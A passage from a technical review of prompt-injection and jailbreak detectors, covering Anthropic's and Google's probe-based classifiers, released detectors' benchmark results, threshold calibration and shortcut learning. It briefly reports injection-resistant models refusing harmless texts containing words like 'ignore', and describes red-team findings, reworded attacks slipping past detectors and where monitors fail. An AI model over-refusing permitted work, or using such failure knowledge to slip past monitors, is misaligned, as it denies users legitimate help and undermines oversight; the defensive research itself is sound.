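*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that the developers of InjecGuard, a prompt-injection detector, generated benign examples around words such as "ignore" and "cancel". They also released NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless prompts containing such words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that these words still affect Granite, a general-purpose guard model, which flagged 1.8% of the NotInject prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three.

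Adding hard benign samples may not reduce false alarms much on prompts of a different kind. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) added such samples to the training data for two text classifiers. This removed nearly all false alarms on prompts that researchers had written to provoke them, but many remained on security-related prompts from public collections. Adding more samples of the same kind did not solve the problem, and Shire and Kim did not test whether samples from the public collections would. For the company, the safest source of hard benign samples is probably its own customers' messages.

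### The January 2026 version

In further testing, Anthropic found attacks that got past the first system, largely because one classifier examined the prompt and the other examined the answer without the prompt, and an answer can look harmless when read alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the prompt as the model generates the answer. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per query, but the computation required rose by 50%.

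To reduce computation, Anthropic split the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flagged exchange only gets a second check. In the first design of this kind, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage, and total computation fell by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of 3, and the two-stage arrangement accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

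Anthropic then used a linear probe as the first stage. The probe has to give a score after every token, but each training label describes a whole exchange. If the probe simply learned to predict the label at each token, it would learn to be suspicious of harmless openings that happen to precede harmful requests. A single token with an unusual activation could also stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues deal with these problems by averaging the scores of the last $M$ tokens and then giving each position its own weight $a_t$ in training:

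$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k},\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Training used $M=16$ and $\tau=1$. Averaging means the probe must give high scores to several tokens in a row before it raises an alarm. The weights concentrate training on the positions with the highest smoothed scores, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening gets little weight, so low scores there add little to the loss. In a harmless exchange, any position with a mistakenly high score gets most of the weight, and training corrects it strongly. Removing either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks succeed. In use, a running average that favours recent tokens replaces the fixed window because it takes less memory.

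Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges by red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a text classifier built from the chat model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. A weighted average of the two scores worked better than either alone, apparently because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used for the test, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is, although equal weights did nearly as well.

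In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the second stage, which combines the probe's score (weighted 0.55) with the text classifier's (weighted 0.45). The table compares this system with its predecessors. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

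| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

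Anthropic reports a 40-fold fall in compute relative to the exchange classifier, but the fall is about 29-fold relative to the last generation. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial, which Anthropic compares with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The fairer comparison is with the 0.073% in the table, from Anthropic's own rerun of the older design. By that measure, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

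In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions at half the unguarded level of detail. The difference in vulnerability rates is uncertain because red-teamers found only one vulnerability in the final system. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 queries, but if each query is an independent attempt, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions partway through.

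Anthropic ran all these tests itself. It recruited and paid the red-teamers, chose the questions and graded the answers with its own models. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks against the system with two text classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a reward programme is therefore evidence about how much effort an attack takes, and does not show that no such jailbreak exists.

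### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a similar system for a different kind of misuse. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are particularly hard to distinguish from harmless ones, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The benign set included random user traffic and "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions such as how a well-known data breach happened. Security experts selected and labelled the short hard negatives.

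The main difficulty was prompt length, since the researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones. In the table, the first column shows the false-positive rate on short, hard benign samples, and the other columns show the share of attacks missed. The "rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that another model reworded to get past detectors. The first three detectors are probes, and the last is a general language model instructed to classify prompts.

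| Detector | Hard benign samples flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Learned weighting of tokens | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest average over a short window | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt misses a short attack in a long one. For example, if 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is still about −0.999. The third probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a short attack can still raise the score. Training on long prompts also worked, but it multiplied the training cost by 22. The 1.4% that Anthropic reports for its probe comes from exchanges of at most 20,000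 tokens, so it is weak evidence about much longer prompts.

None of the probes in the table did well on rewritten attacks. A variant of the third probe keeps the highest-scoring single tokens instead of the highest-scoring window. It missed 23.0% of rewritten attacks, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate. It flagged 12.8% of the short hard benign samples, about twice as many as the third probe, but 0.5% of ordinary short prompts. The probe that missed the fewest rewritten attacks (3.9%) flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

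Like Anthropic, Google's researchers got better results by combining a stage that needs little compute with one that needs more. Their system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining prompts to a language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google used these findings when it put probes into its public Gemini services. Both companies chose the data and measured the results in their own tests.

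### Released prompt-injection detectors

A company without its own language model usually starts with a detector that someone else has trained and released. Liu tested fifteen released detectors on the kind of text an assistant receives from tools, such as database records, calendar entries and web pages. To make sure the benign samples were labelled correctly, he ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each benchmark task without a language model or any attacks. He then placed attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output malicious if it had changed.

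The table gives detection rates for eight of the detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%. AgentDojo covers office, travel and banking tasks. τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline, so it is the closest to the company's own case. BIPIA consists of e-mails, tables and answers about code. Agent inputs are text in the form a tool-using assistant receives.

| Detector | Year | Parameters | Agent inputs in training, according to the developer | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
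|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 2024 | 184 million | no | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 2025 | 184 million | no | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 2025 | 71 million | no | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 2025 | 279 million | no | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 2026 | 68 million | yes | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 2026 | 1.5 billion | no | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
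| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 308 million | in evaluation only | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 308 million | yes | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

These figures favour the detectors, because Liu set each threshold on the same benign samples he tested on and did not include adaptive attackers. Even so, the results for a single detector vary widely between benchmarks. PIGuard, which gives the same scores as InjecGuard, caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA and 2.1% in AgentDojo. PIGuard's published training data contain 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, and a search of its main training sources found no overlap with any of the three benchmarks.

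Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and a smaller comparison supports him. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack texts that he used in τ-bench, but only as short, separate prompts. When the same texts appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the rest, so training on an attack made no apparent difference once the surrounding text changed. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough public training data for this kind of audit. The other detectors' results are less consistent with his conclusion. Sheltron's developer reports training it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of attacks in AgentDojo. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 did fairly well on both agent benchmarks, although Meta declared no agent data in its training.

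Size was a poor guide to performance. Prismor is more than twenty times as large as Sheltron but caught far fewer attacks in τ-bench. Liu also tested two general language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by giving them the user's request and each tool output and asking whether the output was an attempt to make the assistant do something else. These models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best of the small detectors.

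Another outside comparison was less favourable to Prompt Guard 2. *WebAgentGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught about 2% of attacks in one test on web-browsing assistants, while its predecessor caught 33%. The test did not hold false positives at 1%, so these figures are not directly comparable with Liu's, but they show that one good benchmark result is not enough reason to choose a detector.

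The company could fine-tune a released detector on its own attack samples, but this can make the detector worse at what it already does well. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 on a new kind of attack for three passes through the data, and its false-positive rate on ordinary Wikipedia text rose from 0 to 47%. PIGuard deteriorated in the same way, but a probe on fixed activations did not, perhaps because training a probe changes only a few weights and none in the underlying model. If the company fine-tunes a text classifier, it should measure false positives on ordinary text after every pass, and stop or add benign samples if they rise.

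## Setting the alarm threshold with benign samples

Every detector described so far scores each message, and the company must choose the score above which it will block a message or pass it to an employee. Benign samples are enough to choose this threshold, but not to measure the detection rate.

### From a score to an alarm

The company runs the finished detector on benign messages that it did not use for training, and ranks them by score. If it has 2,000 messages and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, it places the threshold so that 20 of them score above it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this rule as

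$$\tau_\alpha=Q_{1-\alpha}\bigl(\{s(x):x\in C\}\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the calibration set (the benign samples set aside to choose the threshold), $s(x)$ is the score of sample $x$, $\alpha$ is the accepted false-positive rate, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the quantile that a share $\alpha$ of the scores exceed.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, adds a small correction that turns this rule into a guarantee. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to e-mail detectors. For each new message they count how many of the $n$ benign samples score at least as high. If that count is $b$, the message's p-value is

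$$p=\frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

If 7 of 1,999 benign samples score at least as high as the message, the p-value is 8/2,000, or 0.4%. The company raises an alarm when the p-value is at most $\alpha$, so with a 1% target it raises one when 19 or fewer benign samples score at least as high as the message.

The guarantee assumes that future benign messages are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the old messages and the new one is equally likely. A new benign message is then equally likely to take any of the 2,000 ranks, so its chance of landing in the top 20 is 1%. The p-value is not the probability that a message is an attack, and the guarantee does not cover the detection rate. With n benign samples, the p-value can't fall below 1/(n+1), so a company with fewer than 1,999 samples could never raise an alarm at a target of 0.05%.

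Bista and colleagues tested the method on a fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, and on two chat models that they asked for a probability. Aiming for a 1% false-positive rate, they set the ordinary thresholds on a mixed validation set and the conformal thresholds on 2,000 legitimate e-mails. About 71% of the malicious e-mails were spam and the rest were phishing.

| Detector | Different scores | Ordinary threshold: detection | Ordinary threshold: false positives | Conformal: detection | Conformal: false positives |
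|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

When hundreds of e-mails share one score, a threshold has to flag all of them or none. The conformal formula counts ties against raising an alarm, so it lets the whole group through if flagging it would exceed the target false-positive rate. This kept false positives down but reduced GPT-4o's detections by a third. Averaging three randomised runs of GPT-4o gave 105 different scores, and detection rose to 73.2% with 0.5% false positives. Conformal calibration doesn't improve how the scores rank the e-mails, and someone who knew the test labels could have picked the same thresholds by hand.

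The guarantee also holds only on average over all possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that a company with one "unlucky" set may exceed its target on every future day. With 100 benign samples and a 1% target, the detector raises an alarm only for scores above the highest benign score. Its true false-positive rate then has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of exceeding 1% and a 13% chance of exceeding 2%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value that is valid for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets, though it sometimes leads to fewer detections. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate samples. When they repeatedly redrew BERT's calibration set, the false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points with 100 samples and 0.2 with 1,000.

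Unnoticed attacks in the benign set usually make the threshold too high, because attacks tend to score high. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that this contamination tends to make the p-values too cautious. If 10 of the company's 2,000 "benign" messages are attacks with top scores, and the threshold is set so that 20 messages score above it, only 10 of those 20 are benign. The false-positive rate is then about 0.5% instead of 1%, and the detector misses attacks that it could have caught.

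### When attacks are rare

Whether a false-positive rate is tolerable depends on how many benign messages arrive for each attack. If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector catches 90 attacks and flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign requests, so its precision is 90/1,090, or about 8%. If an employee needs two minutes to check an alarm, a day's alarms take 36 hours. Catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

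Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) traces the warning to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions. Erbacher thinks people still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be. The same arithmetic applies to prompt injection. Shire and Kim calculate that one detector's precision would fall from 89% with nine benign prompts per attack to 7% with 999. In the e-mail experiment, Bista and colleagues assumed that 2% of messages were malicious. At that rate, replacing BERT's ordinary threshold with the conformal one reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 e-mails and raised precision from 71% to 78%.

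A defender can also set a target precision directly. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, works with conformal p-values. For a batch of $m$ messages, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $qk/m$, and flags the $k$ messages with the smallest p-values. The expected share of false alarms among the flagged messages is then at most $q$. This requires a large benign set when attacks are rare. To flag 180 of a million messages with $q$ at 0.5, their p-values must all be 0.009% or less, which requires at least about 11,100 benign samples.

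### How many benign samples a claim needs

Suppose the company wants to claim that its detector flags no more than 0.05% of benign messages. (Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged 0.05% of production traffic.) It tests the detector on $n$ fresh benign messages and gets no alarms. If the true rate were $f$, the chance of this result would be $(1-f)^n$. The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5%. The limit is where

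$$(1-f)^n=0.05,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}\approx\frac{3}{f}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-f)$ is about $-f$ when $f$ is small. No alarm in $n$ samples therefore bounds the rate at about $3/n$, and a bound of 0.05% takes about 6,000 samples. A single alarm raises the requirement to about 9,500.

The detector's false alarm rate has to be well below 0.05% for it to have a good chance of passing. A detector with a true rate of exactly 0.05% would raise at least one false alarm in 95% of such tests, while one with a rate of 0.005% would pass about 74% of the time.

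Measuring the rate takes far more samples than bounding it. A 95% confidence interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{f(1-f)/n}$ on either side of the estimate. Setting this equal to a fifth of $f$ gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2\frac{1-f}{f}\approx\frac{96}{f}$$

The company needs to see roughly 96 false alarms, which takes about 190,000 benign samples at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. The lower the rate, the longer it must wait.

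| False-positive rate | Samples to bound it, with no alarms | Samples to estimate it to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 190,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 960,000 |

These figures assume independent messages, so 6,000 messages from 50 customers provide less information than 6,000 from different people. The company can count all 190,000 live messages by machine and inspect only the hundred or so that the detector flags. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, these include about 19 attacks, which hardly affects the total.

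### Benign samples from another source

Even a large benign set gives the wrong threshold if its samples differ from the inputs the detector will see in use. Tehabsim and colleagues tested five jailbreak detectors on four open chat models. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then ran the detectors on benign prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations. On the first, ToxicChat, the detector MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored benign and malicious prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign prompts. On the second, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model had false-positive rates above 5%. Setting MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower false-positive rates, so the small number of Dolly prompts doesn't explain the high rates.

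Setting new thresholds with ToxicChat reduced MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered the detection rate, because many detections had depended on thresholds that caused too many false alarms. On the chat model Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate over twelve types of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. MTK detected only 11.4% of one type, even though the AUC for that type was 0.942. Allowing 7.6% false positives instead of 5.4% would have caught every attack of that type, because their scores lay close together just below the threshold. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors that use the model's internals had an average detection rate above 41.6% on any chat model.

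A change of source affected the e-mail detectors less. BERT, calibrated on one collection of legitimate e-mail for a 1% false-alarm rate, flagged 2.1% of another. In general, if the distributions of old and new benign messages differ by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event), the conformal limit on the false-alarm rate rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha+\varepsilon$. For a company that aims for 0.05%, this limit is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is tiny, so its own recent traffic is the natural source of calibration messages.

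### NotInject and over-flagging

An overall false-positive rate can hide a group of harmless messages that the detector nearly always flags. For prompt injection, NotInject measures false positives on 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built it by ranking words by frequency in a benign and a malicious collection and picking those that ranked much higher in the malicious one. GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed words with no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of the remaining 113 words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three. It then checked the sentences for possible injections, and people reviewed them all.

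The table converts Li and Liu's accuracies into shares flagged. The ordinary benign prompts and the attacks come from other public collections.

| Detector | NotInject flagged | Ordinary benign flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
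| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Every prompt in NotInject is benign, so a detector that never raises an alarm would get a perfect score, yet Li and Liu compare the results with random guessing at 50%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one NotInject prompt but also missed most attacks, so NotInject results mean little without a detection rate.

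To reduce over-flagging in their own detector, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded which ones it flagged as attacks. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless samples using these tokens, then retrained the detector from scratch with the samples added. The share of NotInject that it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. But GPT-4o-mini had also written NotInject's sentences in much the same way, so some of the gain may come from the detector's familiarity with that model's style.

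Several later detectors flag much less of NotInject. *CourtGuard* (2025) reports that detectors built on the general language model Phi did not flag 99.1% of it. In *Safety Reconstructed*, two guard models, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none of the 339 prompts. By the $3/n$ rule, this puts an upper bound of 0.9% on their false alarm rate for such prompts, though it doesn't show that they can catch injections. A single change to a detector can also increase false alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a rule-based system that flagged 3 of the prompts, then 13 after its developers added a rule that reacted to requests such as "show me the instructions for a chemistry demonstration".

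Models trained to resist injections can have the same weakness. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that one of them, StruQ, refused about 70% of harmless texts containing words such as "ignore". Another, SecAlign, refused 3% to 7% of such texts on general subjects but 45% to 65% of those about security. The test had only 61 samples, so these percentages are rough.

### What happens to confidence when attacks change

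Many applications treat a low detector score as evidence that a message is safe. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested this assumption on ProtectAI v2 and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. For each detector, Biswas set a threshold at the 99% quantile of its scores on 399 benign prompts from a public collection that also contains 263 direct injections. Only about four benign prompts score above each threshold, so the true false-positive rate could easily be half or double the intended 1%.

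Biswas then kept the thresholds fixed and changed the data. One test used e-mails and tables from BIPIA with hidden instructions, along with 778 clean documents for comparison. In 60 cases the instruction inserted a scam or misinformation, and in 150 it hijacked the task, for example by making the model answer in another language. Another test used 396 jailbreaks and 398 harmless prompts, and the last used NotInject. Biswas also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, as a judge. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of benign samples flagged.

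| Test data | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, large | Prompt Guard 2, small | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% | 31.2% / 1.0% |
| Hidden scams and misinformation | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% | 46.7% / 0.1% |
| Hidden hijacks | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% | 80.5% / 0.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% | 8.1% / 8.8% |
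| NotInject | – / 46.0% | – / 19.2% | – / 13.0% | – / 2.9% |

Biswas measured confidence by averaging $1-p$ over the missed attacks, where $p$ is the detector's score read as a probability of attack. The average was between 0.99 and 1 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it, regardless of how many attacks the detector missed. Biswas acknowledges that this is partly a result of the thresholds. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so any attack it missed had a $1-p$ above 0.996. But the missed attacks also scored well below the thresholds, at about 0.001 to 0.007 on average for the three released detectors. A company that had an employee review only inputs with middling scores would therefore miss these attacks.

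The usual check on such probabilities is the calibration error, which groups samples by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its actual share of attacks. A low error can be misleading when attacks are rare. On hidden scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an error of 0.062, but only 60 of the 838 samples were attacks, so a detector that gave every sample a score of 0 would have an error of just 0.072. On the attacks alone, Prompt Guard 2's error was 0.907, because it gave them an average score of about 0.09 when the correct score was 1. It still caught 78% of them because its threshold was so low, so its scores carried some information for ranking samples even though they were useless as probabilities.

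Biswas ran the hidden instructions on two small open models, and about 40% succeeded. The attacks that ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed succeeded about as often as those they had caught. Automatically rewording a sample of 91 attacks raised the larger Prompt Guard 2's miss rate from 59% to 99%, but it also stopped many of the attacks from working. Only 15% both got past the detector and worked.

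The released detectors still missed most hidden attacks with new thresholds chosen on the clean BIPIA documents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, ProtectAI v2 missed over 98% of both kinds of hidden attack, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 68% of the scams and misinformation and 96% of the hijacks. ProtectAI v2's AUC on the hijacks was 0.424, so it tended to score clean documents above attacked ones. Hard benign samples made an even worse calibration set. With a threshold based on NotInject, ProtectAI v2 missed 95% of direct injections. The Qwen judge separated hijacks from clean documents better, with an AUC of 0.909, but its old threshold flagged only 0.1% of clean documents, a tenth of what Biswas had allowed. A lower threshold set on those documents could catch more attacks without exceeding 1%.

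## Why detectors do worse on new sources and new attacks

A detector can learn the wrong distinction from its samples, and choosing a better threshold won't fix that. Suppose a company takes its benign samples from an archive of customer e-mails and its malicious samples from a public collection of attacks typed into chat boxes. The e-mails have greetings and signatures, and the attacks have neither. A detector that treats a greeting and a signature as proof of safety makes no errors on these samples. If the company sets some of them aside for testing, the detector makes no errors on those either, because they differ in the same way. In use, it lets through any attack that has a greeting and a signature, and flags harmless chat messages that don't.

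Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It predicts the label in the available data but is unrelated to the label's meaning. Here the shortcut is the source of the sample, and more samples from the same two sources would not reveal it.

### Holding out one source at a time

In a held-out-source test, the developer removes a whole dataset from training, tests the detector on it, and repeats this for every dataset. With datasets $D_1,\dots,D_K$, the result for dataset $i$ is

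$$\text{result}_i=\text{metric}\bigl(f_{\mathcal D\setminus D_i},\,D_i\bigr)$$

where $f_{\mathcal D\setminus D_i}$ is a detector trained on all the datasets except $D_i$.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security vendor Zenity, ran this test on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and plain requests for harmful content. Fomin merged one small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 to hold out. Six contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so the label of any prompt in these eleven can be predicted from its source alone.

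The detectors were linear probes on the activations of open language models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 in the held-out-source test. This means that out of every 1,000 pairs of a benign prompt and an attack, the probe scored the benign prompt higher in about 4 pairs in the first test and 88 in the second. The AUC also fell from 0.999 to 0.920 with Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 with Qwen-3.5-4B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 with Qwen-3.5-2B.

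Six of the datasets come with an official test set. For each one, the table compares the probe's accuracy on the test set after training on other samples from that dataset with its accuracy on the dataset when it had seen no samples from it. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out |
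|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office e-mails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (instruction overrides) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The probe's false-positive rate on the Enron e-mails, which are all benign, rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when they were left out of training. Of the other datasets with e-mails, one consists entirely of e-mails with injections and another is 95% malicious. Most of the e-mails left in training were therefore attacks, and the probe may have learned to associate the e-mail format with attacks.

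An average over datasets also hides large differences. The held-out probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, although both contain direct requests for harmful content. In InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, it caught 98.9% of the attacks when run on Llama-3.1-8B's activations and none when run on Qwen-3.5-2B's. A company that changes its assistant's model would therefore have to repeat the whole test.

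### How far shortcuts explain the loss

Fomin trained a second classifier to test whether the activations reveal which dataset a prompt came from. It named the correct dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. This classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play or garbled text. A classifier that used the raw activations was right 89.1% of the time.

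Fomin then looked for features whose value to the attack detector depended on one dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ when the detector trains on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. One feature that fired much more often on attacks than on benign prompts kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset. Among the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

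Fomin tried seven remedies, and none came close to recovering the loss.

| Remedy | Change in held-out result, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the detector for representations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give samples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder weighting | −0.5 |
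| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance benign and malicious samples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of e-mail injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, because the detector also used those directions to recognise attacks. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Reweighting has a more basic limit, because it cannot add attacks to a dataset that contains only benign e-mails.

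The evidence that detectors lose accuracy on new sources is much stronger than the evidence that shortcuts cause the loss. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features identified for Llama, the AUC hardly changed, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts explain the loss. Datasets containing only one class can't fully explain it either, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a fair mixture of attacks and benign prompts. A detector can learn whatever separates the two in one collection, such as the attack writers' habits, and then lose accuracy on other collections where that difference doesn't hold.

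Fomin also states that the probes beat three other detectors, including Prompt Guard 2, at equal false-positive rates on injections hidden in text that the model reads. The detailed figures only partly support this. At a false-positive rate of 3%, the held-out probe caught 60.4% of these attacks, compared with 27.4% for Llama Guard. At 0.4%, however, the probe caught 20.5%, fewer than the 37.3% caught by Prompt Guard 2.

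### New attack families and adaptive attackers

Detecting a familiar attack from a new source is a different problem from detecting a new kind of attack. PIGuard faced the first problem when it had trouble with attack texts it had trained on that appeared inside tool outputs. The image detectors that trained on one attack program and missed another faced the second.

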